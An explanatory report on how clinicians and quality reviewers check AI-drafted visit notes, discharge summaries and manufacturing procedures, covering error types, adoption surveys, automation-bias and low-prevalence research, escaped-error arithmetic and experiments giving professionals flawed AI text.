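# How people check AI-written clinical and regulatory documents, and how errors get past them

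## What is drafted by AI, and who is supposed to check it

A language model is an AI system that produces text by predicting what is likely to follow the text it already has. Hospitals use language models to draft visit notes, discharge summaries and replies to patients. Drug companies use them to draft manufacturing procedures, and regulators use them to prepare review documents. In each case, a named person must approve the draft before it is used. This approval, called sign-off, makes the text part of the official record that other people rely on.

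Whether the arrangement works depends on what the signer can notice, which depends on where the draft came from. Drafts in a clinic and a factory come from quite different sources.

### A visit note

An ambient scribe is a tool that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note from it. In *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026) studied a National Health Service pilot in the English Midlands during 2025. They interviewed 45 people and carried out 16 hours of observation. The clinician greets the patient, asks for consent to record and switches the scribe on, then mostly avoids typing for the rest of the visit. Afterwards the clinician stops the recording, reads the draft and corrects it if necessary.

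*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) traces the steps that turn a recorded conversation into a draft note. A microphone turns the sound in the room into an electrical signal, which the device measures thousands of times a second and stores as numbers. Speech-recognition software works out which words probably fit those numbers, though more than one wording may fit where people mumble or talk over each other. Other software estimates whether the doctor, the patient or a relative spoke each stretch. The language model receives the resulting transcript, along with instructions about the format of the note, and writes the draft a small piece of text at a time.

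Each stage receives only the output of the stage before it. The language model has no access to the consultation, so a misheard word or a wrong speaker label can end up in a well-written paragraph. The risk is higher for some patients than others. Kuhn cites research on home-health visits in which speech recognition transcribed Black patients' speech less accurately than White patients' speech.

The transcript also misses anything that nobody says aloud, such as a nod, a swelling the doctor feels by hand, or the reason for ruling out a diagnosis. Clinicians in the Midlands pilot learned to announce such things, and one GP described talking "as if there was a ghost in the room". After the visit, many still had to add medication doses, details of the patient's history and reimbursement codes to the draft.

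An integrated scribe sits inside the electronic health record, while a stand-alone scribe runs on a phone and the clinician copies its text into the record by hand. Cresswell and colleagues also saw a hospital clinician paste the patient's history, medications and test results from the record into the scribe. Text can go missing or end up in the wrong place during any of these transfers. Medical secretaries, who handled letters and referrals, continued to check quality.

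As Ekstrom (2026) points out in *Beyond Time Saved*, later clinicians use the note for handoffs and decisions about continuing care, coders use it for billing, and it forms part of the medicolegal record. The patient may read it too. A Pennsylvania patient in a KFF Health News report saw the AI summary on the day of a 30-minute visit and could go through the note again at home on the patient portal. Most other readers of a note were not at the visit.

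### A manufacturing procedure

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of legal and technical rules for making medicines of consistent quality. Under GMP, factories work from written procedures, and the company's quality unit must by law approve those procedures, as well as specifications and batch records.

Suppose an engineer needs a procedure for cleaning a mixing vessel between products. The engineer gives a language model the vessel's manual, the existing procedure for a similar vessel, the company's template and a prompt asking for a draft. The model produces numbered steps, a detergent concentration, a water temperature, a soaking time and a list of places to swab for residue. The engineer edits the draft, and colleagues in production comment on it. The quality unit checks the result against the company's requirements and approves it with a dated signature. The procedure then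 takes effect, and operators train on it and sign a log each time they carry it out.

Suppose the draft gives a soaking time of 10 minutes, which is the time for the similar vessel, but the company's own cleaning study supports 30 minutes. Ten minutes looks like an ordinary soaking time. If nobody checks the study, operators will soak the vessel for 10 minutes at every clean, and each signed log will show that they followed the procedure.

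A mistake in a visit note usually affects one patient, whereas a mistake in a procedure repeats with every batch. The doctor who reviews a visit note was at the visit, and there may be a recording of it. A procedure describes work that hasn't happened yet, and the facts it should agree with are spread across a manual, a study report and the company's filings with regulators, so the reviewer has to know which of these to check.

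### Errors that read well

Typists' errors tend to be easy to see, such as misspellings or sentences that break off. Older dictation software confuses words that sound alike, which often produces nonsense, though "hypotension" in place of "hypertension" can read perfectly well. A language model selects words that fit what comes before, so its errors generally fit too. If most notes of a certain kind include a normal chest examination, the model is likely to include one whether or not anyone examined the chest. Kuhn warns that fluent text may discourage the scrutiny needed to find such errors. The same request can also produce different wording or content on another occasion, so one good draft does not guarantee that the next will be good.

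Four kinds of error come up throughout the research on AI drafts. The examples here are invented.

| Error | Meaning | In the consultation | In the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Content that the source does not support | The doctor never listens to the chest | "Lungs clear on both sides" |
| Omission | Relevant content in the source that is missing from the draft | "Penicillin gave me a rash" | Nothing about penicillin |
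| Misattribution | A statement assigned to the wrong person | "My sister had a clot in her leg" | "Past history of a clot in the leg" |
| Wrong negation | An absent finding that appears as present, or the reverse | "No chest pain, just breathless on the stairs" | "Chest pain and breathlessness on the stairs" |

These categories overlap. Under a broad definition, the sister's clot is also a hallucination, because the source does not support the claim that the patient had a clot. Kuhn places reversed meanings under unsupported or incorrect content and treats speaker errors separately. Other researchers may sort them differently, so a published hallucination rate means little unless readers know which errors were counted. Some errors fit none of the rows well. For example, a patient may give a dose as 10 mg and correct it to 5 mg a few minutes later. A draft that records 10 mg matches something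 the patient said but is still wrong.

A reader cannot see omissions on the page. They made up about three-quarters of the errors in one simulated test of five scribe products that Kuhn reviews. The draft without the penicillin rash looks complete and tidy, so a reviewer will find the error only by already knowing about the rash or looking for it.

### How many people use these tools

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* gives the clearest breakdown of physicians' AI use by type of document. It ran from mid-January to early February 2026, and 1,342 US physicians answered the question about current use. Thirty per cent used AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, up from 20% in 2024. Twenty-eight per cent used it for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, up from 21%, and 19% used it to draft replies to patients'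 portal messages, up from 9%. Overall, 72% reported at least one actual use. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

Doximity, an online network for US doctors that also offers them AI tools, found almost the same level for scribes and other voice-based documentation, at 29% in January 2026, up from 20% in April 2025. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) covers a later Doximity survey, in which more than half of physician respondents used AI daily by November 2026. That figure includes searches of the medical literature and clinical decision support, so it doesn't show how many notes AI drafts.

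Adoption rates are higher when measured by hospital than by doctor. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reports that 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals on Epic, the country's largest electronic record system, had adopted an ambient tool by June 2025. The study counted a hospital as an adopter if its parent health system had installed a tool or was still installing one. Mass General Brigham describes a study of more than 1,800 scribe users in which only 32% used the tool in more than half of their visits. Bruce (2026), in *Ambient AI adoption isn't going as planned*, reports 48% adoption at Stanford Health Care, where executives had expected 30% at that stage.

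Reported use of ambient scribes among UK GPs rose from 14% of 1,003 respondents in August 2025, in the survey *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, to 40% of 598 in Barts Charity's *4 in 10 GPs use AI scribes despite concerns*, published in June 2026. GPs in the Barts survey who used a scribe did so in 60% of their consultations on average. If GPs with and without scribes see similar numbers of patients, AI would produce a draft for roughly one consultation in four. Part of the rise probably reflects who answered each survey. Australian estimates also vary between surveys. In a November 2025 poll, 40% of respondents used scribes (Wisbey, 2025), while The Medical Republic's *How many GPs are actually using AI scribes?* reports that 18.7% of 1,535 GPs said they personally used one for consulting. The Medical Republic attributes much of the confusion to differing ideas of what "use" means.

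None of these surveys counts drug manufacturing.

### Tools the organisation chose, and tools it did not

The adoption figures include both products that an organisation has bought and installed and tools that staff found for themselves, such as ChatGPT and other public chatbots. The Royal College of General Practitioners' *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* draws on a 2025 survey of 2,108 UK GPs. Healthcare Management's *Over quarter of GPs use AI but national policy 'failing'* reports that 13% used AI tools from their practice, 11% used tools they had found themselves and 4% used both, so tools GPs found themselves were about as common as those their practice provided.

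Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* covers a December 2025 survey of 518 US healthcare staff, including administrators. Seventeen per cent had used an unauthorised tool, and one in ten had used one for direct patient care. Wolters Kluwer, which ran the survey, sells AI to healthcare organisations, so it has an interest in contrasting its products with unapproved ones. Respondents may also have under-reported use that breaks their employer's rules. A smaller survey, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Shadow AI goes ‘mainstream’ in healthcare*, found that staff commonly used general chatbots to write patient letters and portal messages, which people outside the organisation will read and may act on.

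An organisation that installs a scribe can control its templates and may be able to keep the transcript for checking. In the Midlands pilot, a supplier recalled that clinicians wanted to adjust their own prompts, but the provider organisation refused because it had not approved the resulting letters. When a member of staff types facts into a public chatbot and pastes the answer into a letter, the only source to check it against is what that person typed, and the organisation may have no sign that the letter began as an AI draft.

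### What "checking" can mean

Instructions to staff usually ask them to review the draft. The word covers several activities that catch different errors.

The quickest way to check a draft is to read it for sense, looking for statements that are garbled, contradictory or medically odd. A reader doing this will probably notice a tenfold overdose, but has no reason to question a plausible statement such as "Lungs clear on both sides" or a soaking time of 10 minutes, even if it is wrong.

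Clinicians can also compare the draft with their memory of the visit. They can catch the chest examination that never took place, and may remember the penicillin rash, particularly if they read the draft before seeing the next patient. But the draft may be a poor reminder. A few users interviewed about the Midlands pilot said that AI summaries, unlike their own notes, did not bring the consultation back to mind. The effect may not be general, but if it is, using the scribe weakens the memory that this check relies on. The quality unit cannot check a procedure this way, except by recalling similar ones.

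Comparing the draft with its source takes longer than reading the draft alone, but it can catch more errors. The source may be the recording, the transcript, the equipment manual or the cleaning study. Some products link statements in the draft to the passage or recording they came from. These links make it easier to check what the draft says, but they don't help with omissions. To notice that an allergy was left out, the reviewer has to start from the source and check that everything important reached the draft. If the transcript is wrong, the reviewer can find the error only by going back to the recording, and listening to a whole consultation again would use up the time that the scribe was meant to save.

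In Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 77% of clinicians said they verify what AI gives them, mostly by consulting trusted medical databases or following citations and source links. A medical database can confirm that 5 mg is a normal dose of a drug, but not that a particular patient takes that dose, or takes the drug at all.

Finally, a second person can check the draft. A secretary may notice that a referral letter doesn't match the record, and a quality reviewer may remember the cleaning study. What the second person adds depends largely on which documents they have. If they have only the draft, they are again reading just to see whether it makes sense, perhaps less carefully because a colleague has already read it.

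Someone who signs a document may have done any of these checks or only glanced at the text. The signature shows who took responsibility, but not what they compared the text with. "Detection rate" is researchers' term for the share of errors in drafts that the reviewer finds and corrects, and an escaped error is one that is still in the document after sign-off. Corrections are easy to count because they appear in the editing record, but it is harder to tell how many errors escaped, and those are the ones that reach patients and factory floors.

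## Why careful people miss errors: theory and arithmetic

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, were asking why pilots and plant operators overlook the mistakes of automatic systems long before language models wrote discharge summaries. Carelessness explains some of these oversights. Many of the others happen because of how attention works and how long a proper check takes, and conscientious experts make them too.

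### Trusting too much or too little

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined terms that later researchers adopted. Use is the operator's choice to turn automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that the operator monitors it poorly or makes biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, often because it has given too many false alarms. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate what they can and leave the rest to a person, without considering how well anyone can do it.

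Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Doctors can make similar mistakes with scribe notes, either by signing every note unread or by retyping every good draft.

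The ideal is calibrated trust, which matches the tool's reliability on the task at hand. This is difficult with language models because a model's writing may be equally fluent when it handles a sore throat well and a complicated medication history badly.

### Attention

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, describes two overlapping problems. Complacency is poor monitoring of automation, and it appears when other tasks compete for people's attention. A GP checking a draft while a patient waits is in this position. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking. People may follow bad advice, or fail to act because the system gave them no prompt.

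Experts show both complacency and automation bias, according to the review. Practice alone does not cure complacency, training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and the bias can affect teams as well as individuals. If that holds for AI drafts, telling people to "review carefully" will achieve little. But the review predates language models, and some kinds of training may work better for people checking drafts than they did for people using older decision aids.

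Attention also falls with time. In classic vigilance experiments, people watch a display for brief, occasional signals and catch fewer of them as the session goes on. Checking a draft is easier in one respect, because the text stays on the screen until the reader moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same point about X-ray images. But a reader can still pass over a sentence without taking it in.

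In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 participants each search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. After one in four displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. When their minds had wandered, they were less accurate and took longer to decide that no T was present. So a reviewer who spends a long time on a draft has not necessarily read it closely.

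### Rare errors are easier to miss

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes early laboratory work in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload of a hospital screening service over nine months, which brought the share of cases with cancer to about 1%. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. The comparison is imperfect because the readers in the laboratory knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers.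 Evans and colleagues think this would, if anything, have made them less motivated.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people demanded more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. This threshold rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but people's ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. The rise tended to be larger in smaller studies, so the true average is probably lower. The effect was also stronger when people learned after every display whether they had been right. A doctor who signs a faulty note seldom hears about it, so laboratory figures may overstate the effect in clinics.

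Dewis and colleagues offer a rival explanation, mind wandering, which accounted for most of the extra misses in most of their analyses. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) also attributes many misses to hasty responses that people can correct if given the chance. The remedy depends on the cause. Telling reviewers that errors are common might lower their threshold for flagging one, but it won't do much for a reviewer whose mind is wandering.

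All these experiments use images or simple displays. A tumour looks at least slightly different from healthy tissue, whereas a false "Lungs clear on both sides" looks just like a true one. The findings give reason to expect that reviewers will miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer, but the size of the effect could be quite different in text.

### The cost of checking

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found automation bias in people doing a single task as well as in people doing several at once. Many human-factors researchers had believed that it arose only with several tasks. The single task was typically a diagnosis, and the bias appeared when working out whether the automation was right took a lot of mental effort. The review screened 890 papers and analysed the 40 that met its criteria, six of them from health care. Few of the studies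 had tested the bias statistically against a control condition, so the pattern is only suggestive.

Checking a dose against an open medication list takes seconds. To check the 10-minute soaking time in the cleaning procedure, a reviewer has to find the cleaning study and work out whether it covers the vessel being cleaned. The same conscientious reviewer may do the first check every time and skip the second.

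The fewer errors an AI tool makes, the more tempting it is to skip checking its drafts. Suppose a check takes two minutes and finds an error in one draft out of 100. The reviewer then spends a little over three hours checking for each error found. If the check finds an error in only one draft out of 500, that rises to nearly 17 hours. The reviewer spends that time, but a missed error usually harms someone else.

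### Why omissions are harder to find

A false statement is on the page, where a reviewer can question it. If a note has 40 statements, the reviewer can check each one and then stop. To look for omissions, the reviewer has to search the whole consultation. People speak perhaps 2,000 words in 15 minutes, and any of them might contain the fact missing from the draft.

Omissions are also harder to catch than false statements because the reviewer has to remember the missing fact without a prompt. A note that says "No known allergies" may remind the doctor that the patient mentioned a rash after penicillin, but a note that doesn't mention allergies gives no such reminder.

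Reviewers also have no obvious point at which to stop looking. Caruso and colleagues describe a leading model of visual search in which people have one threshold for deciding that something is a target and another for giving up. A reviewer looking for missing content relies heavily on the threshold for giving up, which fatigue and a full waiting room can lower.

Sometimes a document leaves out the reasoning. A discharge summary may list a new drug correctly without explaining why the patient takes it or when to stop. In *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) use the term "reconstructive verification" for going back to the records to recover reasons, context or the order of events.

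### The escaped-error formula

The share of documents that still contain an error after sign-off depends on how often drafts are wrong and how often reviewers notice:

escaped errors = draft error rate × (1 − detection rate)

The simplest form of the formula assumes that each draft has at most one error and that the reviewer adds none. The numbers below are invented to show how it works.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts (5%) contain one error each. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors, they correct 40 and miss 10, so 1.0% of the signed documents contain an error. The organisation then switches to a better model, and only 20 of 1,000 drafts (2%) contain an error. Reviewers come to trust the model and catch only 40% of the errors. They correct eight and miss 12, so 1.2% of the signed documents contain an error, slightly more than before the switch, even though the drafts are better.

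| Detection rate | Documents with an escaped error, old model (5% of drafts wrong) | Documents with an escaped error, better model (2% of drafts wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 60% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

If reviewers catch half of the better model's errors, 1.0% of documents still contain an error, the same as with the old model. If they catch more than half, the share is lower, and if they keep catching 80%, it is only 0.4%. Switching models can raise the share only if reviewers caught more than 60% of the old model's errors. Had they caught less, more than 2% of the old model's documents would still have contained an error, which is worse than the better model's result even if nobody read its drafts.

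Rarity alone seems unlikely to cut detection by half. The radiologists' detection rate fell only from 88% to 70% when cancers went from half of all cases to about 1%, a far bigger change than from 5% to 2%. Growing trust could add to the fall. Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, argues that a scribe that was wrong half the time would keep doctors alert, while one that is right 95% of the time encourages them to skim. Bala is an analyst at a medical billing firm, and this is an opinion, though it fits the older research. Slides from NASA likewise state that a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails.

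Very rare errors may behave differently. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a search game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If those rates held at the cut-offs themselves, the rarer item would appear and be missed 0.11% of the time, slightly more than the 0.08% for the more common one. Away from the cut-offs the difference shrinks or reverses, so this shows only that a rarer item can escape more often overall.

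The detection rate can also fall while reviewers stay just as careful. Suppose that 40 of the old model's 50 errors were obvious and 10 were subtle, and that reviewers caught all the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones. The better model makes 30 fewer obvious errors but the same 10 subtle ones. Reviewers now catch 10 errors out of 20, so their detection rate drops from 80% to 50%. They have less to correct, but the same 10 subtle errors still reach the record.

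### What a second reviewer adds

Adding a second reviewer looks like an easy solution. If each reviewer catches 80% of errors, and they miss errors independently, both will miss only 4% (20% × 20%). If 5% of drafts contain an error, only 0.2% of documents would still have one after both reviews.

Multiplying the miss rates works only if the two reviewers miss errors independently. If both catch the 40 obvious errors and neither can see the 10 subtle ones, the second reviewer adds nothing and 1.0% of documents still contain an error. More realistically, suppose 30 of the 50 errors are obvious to everyone and each reviewer has an independent 50% chance of catching each of the other 20. One reviewer still catches 80% of the errors and misses 10. Two reviewers miss five, which leaves errors in 0.5% of documents. That is half the rate with one reviewer, but 2.5 times what multiplying the miss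 rates would give.

More generally, let *m* be the average chance that a reviewer misses an error, and let *v* be the variance of that chance from one error to another. Two equally skilled reviewers who work separately will both miss an error with probability *m*² + *v*. Multiplying their average chances gives only *m*², because it ignores that some errors are hard for everybody.

There is some laboratory evidence that a second check tends to miss the same things as the first. In the experiment behind *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people saw the same displays twice. In displays that mixed two types of target, they missed the same type both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected if misses were random. These were repeat searches by one person, so two colleagues might overlap less. The mammogram study gives more reason to think a second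 reader would help. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that colleagues had missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. But the laboratory readers worked under different conditions, with cancer in half the cases, so pairing people under the same conditions may achieve less. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites an earlier experiment in which searching in pairs did not improve the detection of rare targets.

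Each reviewer may also relax because the other is there. If this lowers both detection rates from 80% to 60%, an error remains in 0.8% of documents even if their misses are fully independent. That is barely better than one reviewer working alone at 80%.

### Knowledge, time and authority

Research on attention treats a missed error as something that happens in the reviewer's mind, while Atiku and colleagues look at the job the organisation has given the reviewer. They define "oversight asymmetry" as occurring when a particular person must verify and correct AI output but lacks the knowledge, time or authority to do it effectively. A serious shortage of any one of these is enough if it hinders finding, correcting or escalating a problem. A heavy workload or an error in a draft does not prove asymmetry by itself, nor does a great deal of responsibility, since the person may have everything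 they need.

The quality reviewer who must approve the cleaning procedure lacks the knowledge to question the soaking time without access to the cleaning study. Even with access, a reviewer who has only five minutes per procedure lacks the time to check it. The reviewer may also have the authority to correct this draft but not to change the prompt or template that puts the wrong soaking time into every new one.

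Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises an earlier commentary by van de Sande and colleagues, who list four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. Atiku and colleagues apply similar conditions to one named reviewer and one specific check, so the same person may be well equipped to check a visit note but badly equipped to check a discharge summary.

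M. C. Elish's older idea of the "moral crumple zone" is named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. If residue from one product contaminated the next, the idea would help explain why investigators blamed the person who signed the procedure. It mostly applies after something has gone wrong, whereas Atiku and colleagues want organisations to look for the shortage before they introduce the tool.

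Meaningful human control is a broader standard, well known from debates about autonomous weapons. It requires that people have control in proportion to their responsibility, that a system respond to the relevant human reasons, and that its actions be traceable to people who understand the system. The standard covers the design of the whole arrangement, including who chose the model and who set the deadlines. A company could satisfy itself that it meets this standard and still give one reviewer 30 procedures to approve in a morning.

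Oversight asymmetry is a useful checklist, but the evidence behind it is thin. Atiku and colleagues developed it from online forum discussions and do not estimate how common the problem is. They also give no threshold for when time or knowledge becomes insufficient, so two managers could disagree about the same job. Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, goes further and argues that human oversight of healthcare AI works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as protection, partly because clinicians' working conditions rule out serious questioning of its output. That claim is too sweeping. In the invented example with the old model, review removed four out of five errors, but whether real reviewers do as well needs to be measured.

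### The case for selective checking

Experienced reviewers might reasonably object that nobody should read every line with equal care, since a wrong dose can kill someone and a wrong hobby in the social history almost certainly won't. Bala advises checking medications and diagnoses first. Evans and colleagues also think caution about reporting rare events is usually sensible, although it may serve people badly in cancer screening.

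Another invented example supports the objection. Of 50 errors, 10 are serious and 40 are minor. A reviewer who spreads attention evenly catches 60% of each kind, missing four serious errors and 16 minor ones. A colleague with the same amount of time concentrates on drugs, allergies and diagnoses, and catches 90% of the serious errors but only 40% of the minor ones, missing one serious error and 24 minor ones. Patients are probably safer with the colleague, whose overall detection rate is lower (50% instead of 60%), so a single detection rate can make a reviewer with good judgement look careless.

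The strategy depends on knowing where the serious errors are. Doctors learned where to look partly from people's mistakes, and a language model may go wrong elsewhere, such as in a routine examination finding that nobody would think to question. Reviewers need feedback to learn the new pattern, but they seldom get it, and a model update can change the pattern again. Their judgement may also be weakest when it matters most, since *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites research in which automation bias was especially strong in ambiguous or rare cases and under time pressure.

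Selective reading also does little to catch omissions, because a missing allergy leaves no risky passage to read. A reviewer can address this by starting with a short list of what every note must contain and looking for each item in the draft before reading it through.

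## Experiments in which professionals receive flawed AI text

Researchers can test how well people check AI text by giving some professionals a version with errors and others a version without. If they assign the versions at random, any difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce comes from the errors.

In many of these experiments, the AI suggests a diagnosis and the doctor weighs it against the facts of the case. Checking a draft is a different task because a visit note or discharge summary states facts that the reviewer can compare with a source. A doctor who follows bad diagnostic advice may still notice a wrong dose in a note, so results from one task may not hold for the other.

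### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, run from 20 June to 15 August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians received recommendations that contained deliberate errors for three of the six cases, and the other half received unmodified recommendations.

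Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. Under the marking scheme in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported or contradicted them, for their top diagnosis and for sensible next steps. The group that received errors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the other group. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the top diagnosis alone, it was 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

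These averages cover all six cases, including the three with no inserted errors. If both groups did equally well on those three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

The training did not fully protect the physicians from bad advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with.

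### Is it automation bias?

The registered plan was to treat a larger gap in scores as a sign of stronger automation bias. In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the gap may be only the ordinary effect of wrong information. A doctor who reads a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may also do worse, but that would not be called automation bias.

The objection is valid because both groups in the trial received advice from the same AI. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give other physicians the same advice, word for word, but tell them it came from a colleague. A group with no advice would also help. The control group probably benefited from good recommendations, so part of the 14-point gap could reflect that benefit rather than harm from the errors.

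The scores below are invented to show how such an experiment would work.

| Advice | Labelled as AI | Labelled as a colleague's |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 88% | 86% |
| Wrong | 68% | 72% |

Suppose physicians with no advice score 78%. Wrong advice labelled as AI then costs them 10 points, and correct advice gains them 10, which gives a gap of 20 points between the two AI groups. The gap for a colleague's advice is 14 points. The part of the effect that depends on the AI label is the difference between those gaps:

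effect of the label = (88 − 68) − (86 − 72) = 6 points

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI. Inaccurate advice made participants significantly less accurate whichever label it carried. That supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, but a language model may also write more fluently or sound more certain than a colleague, and an experiment that compares AI and human advice by changing only the label cannot detect the effect of those differences.

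Why doctors accept flawed AI advice matters little to a hospital that only wants to know how often errors get through, but it matters more when choosing a remedy. If doctors trust the advice too much because it comes from AI, the hospital can address the cause directly with a warning cue of the kind tried in the 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. If they would believe any plausible text, they mainly need an easier way to check it.

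There is better evidence that bad advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline. Wrong prompts from older software that marks suspicious areas on medical images have also led readers to miss cancers they had found unaided.

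Experience partly protects professionals from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score on the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

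Those drops are much larger than the gap in the Pakistani trial, but the two studies measured performance differently. Dratsch and colleagues analyzed the cases with wrong suggestions separately and scored each reader's choice of category as right or wrong. Physicians in the Pakistani trial could earn points for sound reasoning even when they chose the wrong diagnosis.

### Drafts of reports and summaries

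A radiology report involves both tasks, because the radiologist interprets the scan and corrects the text. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, asked one radiologist and two trainees to report on 20 chest CT scans. They started some reports from a draft that GPT-4 had produced from the original report, and others from the standard template, which describes a normal chest. The researchers used GPT-4 to insert one to three errors into half of the drafts. Another radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports.

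The median time per report fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 seconds with the AI draft. Signed reports averaged 0.27 significant errors with AI drafts and 0.38 with templates, a difference that was not statistically significant. Acosta and colleagues conclude that drafts can save time while maintaining accuracy, but 59 reports are too few to establish that. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, treating every report as independent, gives a 95% range from 0.45 fewer errors per report with AI drafts to 0.23 more, which would be 60% more errors than with the template.

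The radiologists had false statements to correct in both conditions. For example, the template's "no pleural effusion" is wrong for a patient with fluid around the lungs until someone changes it. The study counted errors in the final reports but did not publish the share of inserted errors that the readers removed, so it gives no detection rate. Four of its authors, including the senior author, worked part-time for a radiology AI company.

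*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) used real patient cases and left the model's own errors in place. The hospital course is the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. For each of 100 admissions in December 2023 at NYU Langone, a New York health system, the researchers obtained one draft by a clinician and one by Epic's AI tool. Ten resident physicians edited the drafts without knowing the source, with 10 minutes to review the record and three minutes to edit. Senior hospital doctors, who also didn't know the source, then rated the edited drafts.

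*Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, a commentary by Subramanian and Rosner (2025), reports that residents changed 32% of the characters in AI drafts and 45% in clinicians' drafts. Overall quality after editing was about the same, with an average difference of 1.70 on a 40-point scale (P = .46). The AI versions were more complete but still contained more hallucinations than the clinicians' versions.

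The residents didn't know which drafts came from AI, so trust in AI specifically can't easily explain the result. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, Small does blame automation bias for errors that slip into records, since busy people find it easy to copy and paste. But the AI drafts in this experiment may have contained more hallucinations to begin with, or ones that were harder to spot. As Subramanian and Rosner point out, the residents also didn't know the patients and may not have had time to find subtle errors. A doctor who had looked after the patient all week might have done better.

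### Replies to patients

In Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), *Editing with AI*, nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in June and July 2025. Together they wrote three answers to each question, 432 in total. They wrote one from scratch, one by directly editing a GPT-4o draft, and one by instructing the model to change its draft. The researchers inserted no errors into the drafts. Other doctors in the study then rated the answers without being told how they had been written.

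Answers that began as AI drafts scored higher for accuracy, completeness and safety than those written from scratch. Raters judged 14 of the 144 answers written from scratch to be harmful, compared with seven of the AI drafts edited directly and five of those changed by instruction. Doctors' unaided answers therefore can't be assumed to be free of errors. These answers were also short, averaging about 90 characters, while the AI-assisted ones averaged about 340. Doctors might have written more to a real patient, and the difference in length could have helped raters guess which answers began as AI drafts.

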